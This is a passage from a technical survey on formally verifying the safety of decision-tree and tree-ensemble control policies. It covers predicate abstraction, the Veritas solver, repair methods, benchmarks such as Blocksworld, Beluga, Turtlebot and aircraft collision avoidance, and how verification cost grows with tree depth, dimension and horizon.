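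Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always stops, either with a controller that passes verification or with the answer "unknown". If the search tries every action, it finds a repair whenever some controller on the same grid passes its safety test. VESPA has no such guarantee, and seven of its 60 mountain-car runs ended without a complete proof.

ReachECO repaired every controller that Kresse and colleagues report on, across three tasks. Five cruise controllers, which must keep a car from hitting the one in front, passed verification over an unlimited time horizon. In another task, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test episodes, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether it was real or a false alarm. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing the action in 39 boxes.

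For decision trees, the method would need the extra step of splitting a leaf with a new test, as Bastani and colleagues did by hand for toy Pong. In a docking task, ReachECO changed 3,309 boxes of the grid, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total, which implies a grid of over 300 million boxes. A tree has far fewer and larger leaf regions, and changing the action in a whole leaf could cause new failures. In the one-dimensional example above, the bad decision affects only the states between 0.818 and 0.85, but the leaf covers everything up to 0.85.

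## Predicate abstraction and collision avoidance

VESPA runs out of memory because the number of sets it stores keeps growing with the horizon. Predicate abstraction limits that number from the start. It groups states by whether they satisfy a few conditions, called predicates, such as "the robot is within half a metre of the wall". All states that satisfy the same predicates form one group, so m predicates give at most 2ᵐ groups, however long the system runs. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, uses this idea to verify neural policies. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), extends it to tree ensembles. One of its test cases is a mobile robot that must not hit an obstacle.

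### A robot, a wall and two predicates

The method builds a graph whose nodes are the groups:

1. Draw an edge from group A to group B if the policy takes at least one state in A to a state in B.
2. Look for a path from a group that contains a starting state to a group that contains an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
3. If there is a path, check whether a real run can follow it. If so, the policy is unsafe and that run is a counterexample.
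4. If no run can follow it, the path is spurious. Add a predicate that splits one of the groups on the path, and start again.

A path can be spurious because two consecutive edges may rely on different states in the same group. Classical predicate abstraction includes an edge for every action possible in a state, regardless of the policy. Jain and colleagues keep only the edges that the policy uses, which can remove many dangerous paths.

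For a small example, let d be a robot's distance from a wall. Driving forward reduces d by 1, and stopping leaves it unchanged. The robot starts at d ≥ 3, and d ≤ 0 is a collision. The tree is

```
d ≤ 0.5            forward
0.5 < d ≤ 1.5      stop
d > 1.5            forward
```

The first leaf is a mistake. Training can leave such mistakes in states that no training run visits.

The single predicate d ≤ 0 divides the states into two groups, "crashed" and "not crashed". From d = 0.3 the tree drives the robot into the wall, so the graph has an edge from "not crashed" to "crashed". Every starting state is in the "not crashed" group, so the graph contains a path from the starting states to a collision. No real run follows this path, because a robot that starts at d ≥ 3 cannot hit the wall one step later.

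Adding the predicate d ≤ 0.5 removes the false alarm:

| Group | d ≤ 0 | d ≤ 0.5 | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| d > 0.5 | no | no | itself |
| 0 < d ≤ 0.5 | no | yes | d ≤ 0 |
| d ≤ 0 | yes | yes | (already crashed) |

When d > 1.5, the robot moves to a distance above 0.5, and when d is between 0.5 and 1.5, it stops. It therefore never leaves the first group, so the mistake in the tree does no harm.

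If the predicate were d ≤ 1 instead of d ≤ 0.5, the graph would still contain a path to a collision, and the method would need another round of refinement. The robot can drive from 1.8 to 0.8, and the tree would make it crash from 0.3. Because 0.8 and 0.3 both lie in the group 0 < d ≤ 1, the graph connects these two moves, even though no run leads from one distance to the other.

### Why the proof has no horizon

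Suppose the search reaches no group that contains an unsafe state. If a run is in one of the reached groups, the edge for its next step also leads to a reached group, so the run stays in these groups forever. Their union is therefore an invariant set with no unsafe states. In the example, this set is d > 0.5.

Each search ends because there are finitely many groups, but the refinement may not end if the plant has infinitely many states, since new spurious paths can keep appearing.

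Each edge requires one solver query, which checks whether A contains a state where the policy picks action a and a leads to B. The query contains a single copy of the policy, whereas bounded model checking needs a copy for every step. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, which added the automatic refinement for neural policies, presents this as the method's main advantage. But the number of queries can grow with the square of the number of groups.

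"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in the reach-avoid property defined at the start. Jain and colleagues also use the term "reach-avoid", but they require only that no run enters an unsafe state before it reaches the goal. A policy that circles forever without reaching the goal satisfies this.

### How an ensemble picks an action

In a tree ensemble, each leaf holds one number per action. The ensemble sums these numbers across its trees and takes the action with the highest total. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller give an example with three trees and two actions. In one state, the trees output (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). The totals are (12, 14), so the policy takes the second action, even though the first tree scores the first action much higher.

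An ensemble is still a piecewise-constant policy, but each box on which its action is constant is the intersection of one leaf box from every tree. Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have 16²⁰ leaf combinations, about 10²⁴. Most are impossible because their boxes do not overlap, but a solver has to rule them out efficiently.

Devos, Meert and Davis built a solver called Veritas for this purpose and introduced it in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). To find out whether the policy can pick action a somewhere in a box, Veritas maximises

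T_a(s) − max over b ≠ a of T_b(s),

where T_b(s) is the total for action b. It shrinks the box step by step until the box overlaps only one leaf of each tree. If the value there is positive, the policy picks a throughout the remaining box.

The inner maximum matters if there are more than two actions, because an action can beat each rival in some state without beating all of them in the same state. In *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) found that earlier verifiers compare only two classes at a time, and that a naive extension to more classes can give wrong results.

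A safety proof depends on the negative answers, since a missing edge could hide a real path to an unsafe state. Exact ties could cause such errors. If two actions have the same total, the value is zero, so a test for positive values would miss the edge even if the policy breaks the tie in favour of a. Drawing edges for both actions would be the cautious choice.

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) presents an earlier tool that handles up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20 on data with few input variables, but the tool has no plant model.

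### Turning linear constraints into trees

Veritas accepts only box constraints, which bound each variable separately, but a query about a step of the closed loop must also relate the old state to the new one. Jain and colleagues therefore add the next state's variables to the ensemble as extra inputs and convert every linear constraint into extra trees. These trees lower the tested action's total wherever the state violates the constraint.

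Their example is the constraint y − x = 3 for whole numbers. It could describe a move by three cells, with x as the position before the move and y as the position after it. The pair x = 1, y = 3 violates the constraint, so it gets its own tree:

```
x < 1 ?   yes: 0     no: continue
x < 2 ?   no:  0     yes: continue
y < 3 ?   yes: 0     no: continue
y < 4 ?   no:  0     yes: δ
```

The penalty δ is the lowest possible action total minus the highest. If all totals lie between −2 and 3, then δ = −5. Even an action with a total of 3 drops to −2, so it cannot beat any other action, and Veritas cannot return this pair as a solution. For pairs that satisfy the constraint, all the penalty trees output 0 and the policy's choice does not change.

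Every violating pair needs such a tree. If x and y range from 0 to 9, 7 of the 100 pairs satisfy the constraint, so 93 trees are needed. An equation that relates four such variables, with coefficients of 1 or −1, would need at least 9,000 trees. The number of trees therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables in a single constraint. Jain and colleagues consider this acceptable because most constraints in these queries contain few variables.

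Real-valued variables have infinitely many violating values, so the construction uses the thresholds that already occur in the ensemble. For example, if the constraint is y − x = 1 and the ensemble compares x only with 1.3 and y only with 2.4, these thresholds divide the states into four boxes. In the box where x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4, y − x is more than 1.1, so every state violates the constraint and one penalty tree covers the whole box. Each of the other three boxes contains some states that satisfy the constraint and some that violate it. These boxes get no penalty because the ensemble chooses the same action throughout a box, so if Veritas returns a violating state from one of them, some state in that box satisfies the constraint and gets the same action.

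This version is also exponential in the number of variables, and it grows with the square of the number of thresholds because the paper uses the interval between every pair of thresholds. With ten thresholds per variable, there are 66 intervals per variable and 4,356 boxes for two variables. Most of these are redundant, because the paper's correctness proof needs only the intervals between neighbouring thresholds, which give 11 intervals per variable and 121 boxes.

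The printed theorem also has a gap when several constraints on real variables apply at once. For example, suppose the constraints are y = x + 1 and y = x + 2, and the ensemble has no thresholds on x or y. Each constraint is satisfiable by itself, so neither produces a penalty tree, and Veritas can return a solution although no state satisfies both. The error can only add edges to the graph, so it can cause false alarms but not false proofs. Checking all the constraints on each box together would remove it.

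For constraints joined by "or", Jain and colleagues add an input variable for each option that acts as a switch. An option's penalty trees work only while its switch is on, and one more tree per "or" condition applies the penalty if all its switches are off. Veritas therefore has to turn on at least one option per condition and satisfy it. This takes a single query, whereas splitting ten conditions with two options each would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

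They need this mostly for what they call applicability filtering. In many planning problems, some actions are impossible in some states, and a filtered policy takes the highest-scoring action among the possible ones. The query must then include the conditions under which each action is possible. It also needs a dummy action with the lowest regular total, because otherwise equal penalties on all the real actions would cancel out and Veritas could choose an impossible action.

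### Which policies the method could decide

Three of the benchmark problems have whole-number variables:

- Blocksworld is a classic puzzle about stacking blocks.
- In Transport, a truck delivers packages.
- Beluga models a logistics task at Airbus, in which aircraft parts arrive by transport plane and wait in racks until the factory requests them. A state is unsafe if all the racks are full.

Jain and colleagues trained each ensemble to imitate a neural network. They tried 5 to 30 trees with depth limits from 4 to 15, using both gradient boosting, where each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and random forests, where the trees are trained independently. They simulated each ensemble from 10,000 starting states, discarded any that became unsafe, and kept those with the highest reward. Each verification run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

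Schubert and Höller later ran the same method on these whole-number problems with the same limits and without the applicability filter:

| Problem | Policies | Trees | Depth limit | Decided | Time when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks | 10 | 5–20 | 4–8 | 10 | 2–7 s |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 4 | 5–20 | 8–15 | 4 | 19 s to 53 min |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 4 | 5–30 | 6–15 | 1 | 3.4 h |
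| Transport | 2 | 10–20 | 4–15 | 1 | 18 min |
| Transport with an extra input | 4 | 5–10 | 4–8 | 4 | 8–12 s |
| Beluga | 6 | 5–30 | 4–6 | 6 | 5–26 s |

Predicate abstraction decided 26 of the 30 policies, proving 25 safe and one, the smaller Transport ensemble, unsafe. That ensemble had passed the simulations, but the two results do not conflict because the simulations used the applicability filter and the verification did not.

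The largest ensemble with a proof has 30 trees of depth 8, or up to 7,680 leaves. In the same 8-block problem, the method failed on an ensemble of five trees of depth 6, which also takes action costs as inputs.

Schubert and Höller's own method does better on most of the harder problems. It tracks the exact set of reachable states and stores it as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart over the bits of the state that merges identical parts. The best version computes the policy's choices only for states the search has just reached. It decided 27 policies and cut the time for the largest ensemble from 3.4 hours to 24 minutes. All the versions together decided 29. For the remaining policy, the search showed only that no run of up to 28 steps is unsafe.

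Some versions also stop evaluating trees once the outcome is certain. In one example, an action leads by 13 points with two trees left to evaluate. The other action can gain at most 7 points in the first tree and 5 in the second, so it cannot catch up, and the program can skip both trees. The method requires variables with finitely many values, so it does not apply directly to a robot in continuous space.

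### Solvers, teachers and nuXmv

Jain and colleagues compared Veritas with two general-purpose solvers by running the same queries in Z3 and, encoded as a MILP, in Gurobi. Gurobi was competitive with Veritas on the smallest Blocksworld problems, but on every other problem Veritas was at least ten times faster than both solvers. The paper omits the running times of Z3 and Gurobi, and two of its authors also developed Veritas, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result is still plausible, because a general solver must treat every tree as a set of logical or integer constraints, while Veritas searches the leaf boxes directly.

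The ensembles were also much faster to verify than the networks they imitate, often by orders of magnitude, except for one boosted ensemble for Transport without the filter. Proofs for several ensembles took seconds, while verification of the corresponding network did not finish in 12 hours. The networks needed a different solver, so the comparison covers the solvers as well as the policies. The ensembles usually chose the same action as the network in nearly every state and reached the goal about as often, although good policies for Beluga were sometimes hard to learn.

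Jain and colleagues also translated the closed loop for nuXmv, a standard model checker with no special support for learned policies, and tried six of its algorithms. The one most similar to their method, an explicit form of predicate abstraction, ran out of memory on every problem. Without the filter, the other algorithms did roughly as well as predicate abstraction with Veritas on Beluga and on Transport with the extra input, and with the filter some of them were faster there. Predicate abstraction with Veritas did better on Blocksworld and on most of the plain Transport problems.

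In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues combine verification with repair. They look for faults, which are decisions that lead from a state where safety is still possible to one where it no longer is. They then use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to change the leaf values as little as possible so that the policy takes a different action in each faulty state. If no such values exist, they add trees.

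For one Beluga problem, the original ensemble of 20 trees was unsafe from every starting state. After the program had fixed 2,574 faults and added 19 trees, a verifier based on IC3, another model-checking algorithm, proved the policy safe. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 69 to 100 per cent. In an 8-block Blocksworld problem, repair also led to a proof of safety, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 92 to 78 per cent because the repaired policy sometimes cycles through the same states.

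### The Turtlebot

The Turtlebot 3 is a small wheeled robot that researchers often use for experiments. It measures its distance from obstacles with laser sensors of limited range, and it can rotate left, rotate right or drive forward. Amir and colleagues trained neural policies for it and checked a single decision, whether the robot could choose to drive forward when directly in front of an obstacle. Jain and colleagues extended the check to whole runs, where the robot starts k steps from the nearest obstacle and the proof must show that it never hits one.

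The sensor readings change nonlinearly as the robot moves, but the method requires linear constraints. The plant model therefore over-approximates the sensors by allowing a range of possible readings after each action.

Jain and colleagues used two of the neural policies as teachers, one that passes the single-decision check and one that fails it. For the teacher that passes, verification time stayed constant as k grew, because the same few facts prove safety at every distance. The paper's discussion gives no largest k, and none is needed for this teacher, because the robot can collide only by driving forward when it is directly in front of an obstacle. A policy that never does this is safe from every distance, provided that both checks use the same model.

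Checking whole runs is more useful when a policy fails the single-decision check. The policy may still be safe if its runs never reach the states where it fails, as with the three-leaf tree above. Verification took longer as k grew for the teacher network that fails the single-decision check and for the boosted trees that imitate it, but the random forests remained quick to verify.

The trees were proved safe, even though the network they were trained to imitate fails. Just before the wall, the trees rotate, while the network keeps driving. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, because nothing in the training rewards the trees for disagreeing with the network.

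All of nuXmv's algorithms ran out of time or memory on the Turtlebot. According to Jain and colleagues, these are the first results of policy predicate abstraction for a plant with infinitely many states.

### Aircraft: proofs for networks, not yet for trees

The standard test case for aircraft is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. It has five commands: no turn, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The original design looks up commands in 2 GB of tables. Neural networks that approximate these tables need only 2.4 MB but may introduce errors.

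Claviere, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the closed loop of these networks and two aircraft. Their slides give the plant as

```
ẋ = −v_int sin ψ
ẏ = v_int cos ψ − v_own
ψ̇ = −u
```

where (x, y) is the intruder's position as seen from the own aircraft, which flies in the direction of the y-axis. ψ is the intruder's relative heading, u is the own aircraft's turn rate, and both speeds are constant. A run is unsafe if the intruder comes within 500 feet.

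The analysis follows boxes of states, much like the reachability methods for trees. A single box around all the starting states was too coarse to prove anything, so Claviere and colleagues divided them into 198,764 boxes and subdivided those for which the proof failed. They merged nearby boxes during a run to limit their number. The proof succeeded for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. For the remaining 9.7 per cent, the system may be unsafe or the boxes may be too coarse. The most critical cases were those in which the intruder approaches from the side.

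The printed equations seem incomplete. If the axes turn with the aircraft, ẋ needs the term +uy and ẏ needs the term −ux. Without these terms, turning could not avoid a stationary object straight ahead, because x would stay at zero whatever the turn rate. The slides describe the model as simplified, and the program may have used the full equations. If it did not, the 90.3 per cent figure applies to a different plant.

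In *CAREER*, a summary of a research project that began in 2023, Bak proposes a related approach that rounds the network's inputs to a finite set of values. The rounded controller is a piecewise-constant policy that applies one action in each cell of a grid, which makes it closer to a tree than the original network is. A program can run the network once for each cell instead of analysing its neurons. This method found two unsafe trajectories in a closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu networks.

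As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a closed-loop proof of aircraft collision avoidance for decision trees. The wider field concentrates on neural networks, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys only robot policies based on deep learning. Beluga comes from Airbus but concerns factory racks, not flight. The closest result for drones is the proof by Schilling and colleagues that a quadrotor controlled by a 177-node tree stays in its safety corridor for 30 control periods.

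The closest attempt at a safety proof for cars is the Follow Car task of Cascioli and colleagues, which used an ensemble of 20 trees of depth 5. Before repair, the policy was unsafe from 22.4 per cent of 10,000 test starts, and afterwards from none. If the check of each start was exhaustive, the true share of unsafe starts after repair is below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The verifier then ran out of memory before it could prove the policy safe, as it did on the other two tasks with continuous states, a pendulum and a bouncing ball. Kresse and colleagues did verify cruise controllers, but these consist of lookup tables rather than trees.

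A tree version of ACAS Xu would be a reasonable next target. Existing tools for converting tables to trees could produce the controller, and if the turn rate is constant in each control period, the aircraft's path in that period is a simple arc. The difficulty would be the number of cuts, since a tree that reproduces 2 GB of tables could be very large.

Certification would also require bounds on the probability of failure. Claviere and colleagues cite, as an example, the requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The proofs described so far treat all possible outcomes alike, however unlikely. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend the method to probabilities for neural policies in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. The same extension should be possible for tree ensembles, because the abstraction works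 with any policy for which a solver can answer the queries about single steps.

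## How cost grows with depth, dimension and horizon

Every method described so far needs more time or memory as the tree gets deeper, the plant gains state variables or the horizon gets longer. No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, but proofs in practice usually take far less work than the worst case.

### A tree as a computer program

Schilling and colleagues analyse about the simplest possible plant, in which the action alone determines the change of state (s′ = s + a in discrete time, or ṡ = a in continuous time). They prove that the reach-avoid problem for trees over rational numbers, with polyhedral starting, goal and unsafe sets, is PSPACE-complete with a bounded horizon and undecidable without a bound.

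PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with input size. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

This plant only adds up the actions, so the difficulty has to come from the tree. The hardness proof makes the closed loop simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. For the bounded horizon, the tape is as long as the input plus an end marker on each side. Each tape cell becomes a state variable whose value encodes the symbol in the cell. Two more variables hold the machine's internal state and the position of its head, so an input of n symbols gives n + 4 state variables. One control step carries out one step of the machine:

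1. Tests on the internal state lead to a subtree for that state.
2. Tests on the head position lead to a subtree for that tape cell.
3. Tests on the cell's variable identify the symbol in it.
4. The action at the leaf adds the numbers that turn the old configuration into the new one.

In the paper's example, the machine has three internal states (0 is the start, 2 means "accept") and four symbols, with 2 and 3 encoding the end markers. The input is a single 1. If the machine reads a 1 at the start, it writes a 0, moves right and accepts:

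```
            cell 0   cell 1   cell 2   internal state   head
before         2        1        3            0           1
action         0       −1        0           +2          +1
after          2        0        3            2           2
```

The goal set contains all states in which the internal state is 2, so the closed loop reaches its goal if and only if the machine accepts the input.

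The appendix understates the size of this tree, giving it on the order of |Q| + |A| + n nodes for |Q| internal states and |A| symbols. The tree needs a separate leaf for every combination of internal state, head position and symbol, so it has |Q|·(n + 2)·|A| leaves, or 3·3·4 = 36 in the example. The theorem still holds because this product is also polynomial.

The horizon in this proof equals the number of configurations the machine can have, |Q|·|A|ⁿ⁺²·(n + 2), because a machine that runs for longer must have repeated a configuration. That is 576 steps in the example, but for an input of 100 symbols instead of one, the number of steps has 64 digits. Nobody verifies a controller over such a long horizon, so the theorem alone implies little about horizons of 10 or 200 steps.

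A small construction shows that short horizons are also hard. It starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and k clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false". The plant has one state variable for each formula variable, which starts anywhere in [0, 1] and counts as true above 0.5, and a counter that starts at 0. The tree uses the counter to select a clause and then tests that clause's three variables. If the clause holds, the action adds 1 to the counter, and otherwise it changes nothing. The counter therefore reaches k only from initial states that satisfy the whole formula.

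If the unsafe state is the one where the counter equals k, the closed loop is safe exactly when the formula has no solution. The tree has only about 4k leaves, and the horizon is k steps. Even so, a verifier that was fast on all such trees would also give a fast way to decide whether a formula of this kind has a solution, and no known method is fast on every such formula.

Without a time bound, three state variables are enough to make the problem undecidable. Schilling and colleagues show this by simulating a machine with two counters and a program. Its instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stop. Two state variables hold the counters and the third holds the number of the current instruction. The tree branches on the instruction number and, if necessary, on a counter, so it needs at most two leaves per instruction. Such machines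 can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

This argument requires counters that can grow without limit. If every variable stays within fixed bounds, a run of this plant from a single start visits only finitely many states, so a simulation eventually settles the question. The theorem is also consistent with the unlimited-time proofs in earlier sections, since it only rules out a method that succeeds in every case.

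### Counting leaf sequences

A tree with L leaves can cut a set of states into up to L pieces at every step, and each piece can meet all L leaves again at the next. After T steps there are up to

Lᵀ

leaf sequences, and just as many action sequences if every leaf has its own action. Eight leaves and ten steps give 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Since a tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves, the bound is 2ᵈᵀ. Doubling the depth therefore raises it as much as doubling the horizon. One extra level of tests turns the 1.07 billion into 1.1 trillion.

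Some systems reach this bound. Take the plant x′ = 8x + u and a tree that divides [0, 1] into eight equal intervals, with u = 0 in the first, −1 in the second and so on down to −7. The closed loop stretches each interval onto [0, 1], so all 1.07 billion ten-step sequences of intervals occur. Proving that x stays in [0, 1] still takes only one step, because every interval maps into [0, 1]. The number of sequences therefore matters only for methods that must treat each sequence separately.

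For the simple plant above, deciding whether a failing run exists takes only polynomial memory, because an algorithm can follow one run at a time. The algorithm of Schilling and colleagues computes the full reachable set, so it has to store all the pieces. Its running time is doubly exponential in the number of binary digits of the horizon, which they conjecture is the best possible for computing the full set.

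VESPA, the program of König and colleagues, runs out of memory on cart-pole because it moves all its boxes forward together, one step at a time. It could instead follow one box to the horizon before starting the next. With 128 leaves and 200 steps, at most about 25,400 boxes would then be waiting in memory. But the program would miss most of the duplicates it now drops, so running time might become the limit.

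### Why real proofs take less work

The smaller acrobot tree of Schilling and colleagues has four leaves. Over 500 control periods, there could be as many as 4⁵⁰⁰ leaf sequences, a number with 302 digits, yet the proof took less than two minutes because a set usually passes through the tree in one piece. If sets are cut in only c of the T control periods, and each cut makes at most k pieces, there are at most kᶜ sequences. This is why Schilling and colleagues identify thresholds that a set only partly crosses, more than tree size, as the main source of computation.

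Some leaves are never reached. The mountain-car tree has a leaf for a car that is close to the hilltop and rolling backwards slowly, which a run visits only if the car stalls near the top. Leaves that share an action also reduce the number of cuts. The quadrotor tree has 89 leaves but only eight actions, so on average about 11 leaves share each action.

The plant's dynamics also rule out many leaf sequences. In the one-dimensional example x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with its two leaves, ten steps allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, but only 166 occur when the state starts in [−1, 1], partly because a state that has just crossed zero stays on its new side for at most two readings.

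Instability works in the other direction, because it spreads the states out and makes them cross thresholds more often. In the linearised cart-pole with Gymnasium's update rule, a box with widths w_θ and w_ω in the pole's angle and angular velocity grows in one step to

w_θ + 0.02·w_ω and w_ω + 0.316·w_θ.

In the long run, an uncut box therefore gets about 8 per cent wider per step. Its width doubles every nine steps, so it would double about 22 times over a 200-step proof. The true set spreads just as fast in its unstable direction, so describing it more precisely would not prevent the cuts.

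### More state variables

A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, and each test on the path to a leaf adds at most one of them. A leaf region therefore needs 2n tests to be bounded on every side, which is 8 for cart-pole and 12 for the six-variable quadrotor. The cart-pole trees of König and colleagues have depth 7 and the quadrotor tree has depth 10, so each of their leaf regions is unbounded in at least one direction.

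That growth is linear. Axis-parallel trees approximate slanted boundaries with staircases, and the number of steps grows much faster. On a grid with k cells for each of n variables, a slanted boundary passes through roughly kⁿ⁻¹ cells. With ten cells per variable, the staircase has on the order of ten steps in two dimensions, 1,000 in four and 100,000 in six.

The wrapping effect also gets worse as the plant mixes more variables. If one step of the plant is s′ = Ws and a box has widths w, the smallest box around its image has widths |W|w, where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The new box is exact if W is diagonal. At the opposite extreme, the 45-degree rotation from the section on reachable sets has a counterpart in n dimensions, with all entries 1/√n or −1/√n, which makes the box √n times as wide at every step:

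| State variables | Growth in width per step | Growth in volume per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 | 2 times | 16 times |
| 8 | 2.8 times | 4,096 times |

Manganaris and colleagues report the same problem for neural controllers, where directly combining reachability programs for the network and the plant often made the errors grow rapidly. König and colleagues measured a tiny excess per step for cart-pole, but their measurement excludes this loss because they compared each box with the smallest possible box rather than with the true image.

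Splitting the starting set reduces both the over-approximation and the number of cuts, but dividing each of n variables into k pieces produces kⁿ cells. For the quadrotor's neural controller, Ivanov and colleagues needed only 16 squares because two of the six variables started with a range of values and the rest were fixed. Dividing all six variables into four pieces each would produce 4,096 cells, and at their average of 28 minutes per cell, the proof would take about 80 days. The logical formula from the start of this section shows that a general shortcut is unlikely. Dividing each of its m variables into two pieces produces 2ᵐ cells, one for each row of the formula's truth table.

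Schilling and colleagues mention that splitting only the boundary of the starting set is sometimes enough. Under a fixed action, trajectories of a differential equation cannot cross, so the states inside a set stay inside its moving boundary. In high dimensions this avoids little of the splitting, because most cells lie at the boundary. With ten cells per variable, 59 per cent of them do in four dimensions and 74 per cent in six. Once a threshold cuts the set, the analysis must also track the boundary of each part, including the cut.

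### The proofs side by side

The table lists closed-loop proofs for learned trees for which the tree size, horizon and running time are known. When Schilling and colleagues give two different times, it shows both.

| Plant and source | State variables | Tree | Horizon | Property | Plant model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues | 5 | 33 nodes | 40 steps, repeated without limit | never misses the ball | exact, piecewise affine | under 5 s |
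| Cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues | 4 | 3 nodes | 10 steps | angle within a limit | linearised | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues | 4 | 3 nodes, linear leaves | unlimited | converges to the target | polynomial approximation | 3.9 s |
| Cart-pole, Vasic and colleagues | 4 | 2 to 8 trees | 10 steps | angle within a limit | linearised | 5.5 to 336 s |
| Quadrotor, Schilling and colleagues | 6 | 177 nodes | 30 periods | reach-avoid | nonlinear, continuous time | 84 s or 6.5 min |
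| Cart-pole, Schilling and colleagues | 4 | 5 nodes | unlimited | angle within 0.06 | nonlinear, continuous time, possibly misprinted | 15 or 40 s |
| Acrobot, Schilling and colleagues | 4 | 7 and 9 nodes | 500 periods | reaches a height | nonlinear, continuous time | 101 and 113 s |
| Mountain-car, Schilling and colleagues | 2 | 9 nodes | 200 steps | reaches the hilltop | nonlinear, discrete time | 7 or 16 s |
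| Cart-pole, König and colleagues | 4 | depth 7 | at least 92.7 steps on average | pole and cart within limits | nonlinear, discrete time | median 3 min |
| Mountain-car, König and colleagues | 2 | depth 7 | 200 steps | reaches the hilltop | nonlinear, discrete time | median 23 s |
| 8-block Blocksworld, method of Jain and colleagues | at least one per block | 30 trees of depth 8 | unlimited | never unsafe before the goal | exact, whole numbers | 3.4 h |

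These rows differ in solver, computer, plant and starting set, so they do not show how much an extra level of depth, an extra variable or an extra step adds to the computation. As of October 2026, no closed-loop study appears to vary depth, dimension and horizon separately. The table also includes only successes, so it omits, for instance, the failed attempt at a cart-pole swing-up.

Schilling and colleagues analysed their four plants with the same program on the same laptop. Going by the times in their table, analysing one control period took about 2.8 seconds for the quadrotor, 0.6 for cart-pole, 0.2 for the acrobot and less than 0.1 for mountain-car. The quadrotor has both the largest tree and the most variables, so either could explain why it took longest. Cart-pole took three times as long per period as the acrobot, although its tree is smaller and both plants have four variables. Threshold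 crossings could explain that difference, but so could the acrobot's much smaller initial set.

König and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of tree size. They trained 21 VIPER trees for the same cart-pole task, three for each limit of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 leaves, and verified them all with the same settings. However, they report the number of verified steps for only three of these trees and don't break down time or memory by size. Rerunning their published code could provide the missing figures. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* varies depth alone, from 3 to 8, with 360 random problems per setting, but those problems concern single outputs of an ensemble and don't include a plant.

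Marzari and colleagues see a similar gap for neural policies, where multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks and scalability is the main bottleneck. Neural controllers with a known plant do have shared benchmarks, however. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the seventh round of a competition in which five programs worked on 12 closed-loop benchmarks on the same hardware. In one benchmark, the plant's six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. The front car brakes, and the other car's controller has to keep a safe distance for 50 control periods. Replacing that controller's neural network with trees of increasing depth could show the effect of depth with the plant and horizon held fixed.

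Proofs for neural controllers also tend to start from small sets of initial states. The competition's unicycle benchmark has four state variables, and its initial states lie in a box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in angle and speed. Covering a range of 1 in every variable would take four million such boxes.

### Trees that nobody has verified

Learning a large tree is much easier than verifying one. Bastani and colleagues used a neural network to train a tree with 9,757 nodes for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The tree earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but they did not verify the tree.

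The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, about 55 times as many as the quadrotor tree, so there are 23.8 million possible leaf sequences over two steps. A half-cheetah policy normally receives 17 variables and sets six motor torques. Enclosing a box in 17 dimensions would take 34 tests, two per variable, but each path through a balanced tree of this size has only 12 or 13.

The plant is at least as big an obstacle to a proof as the tree. The simulator computes contact forces numerically at every step as the runner's feet land, slide and lift off, and this computation is hard to write as a short list of constraints. The standard task also defines no unsafe states, so a proof would first need a property to establish, such as "the runner never lands on its back".

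The quadrotor, with six state variables, may still be the largest physical plant for which anyone has verified a decision-tree controller. König and colleagues mention no larger one in their 2026 review of related work. The 8-block Blocksworld problem probably has more variables, but they take only finitely many values.
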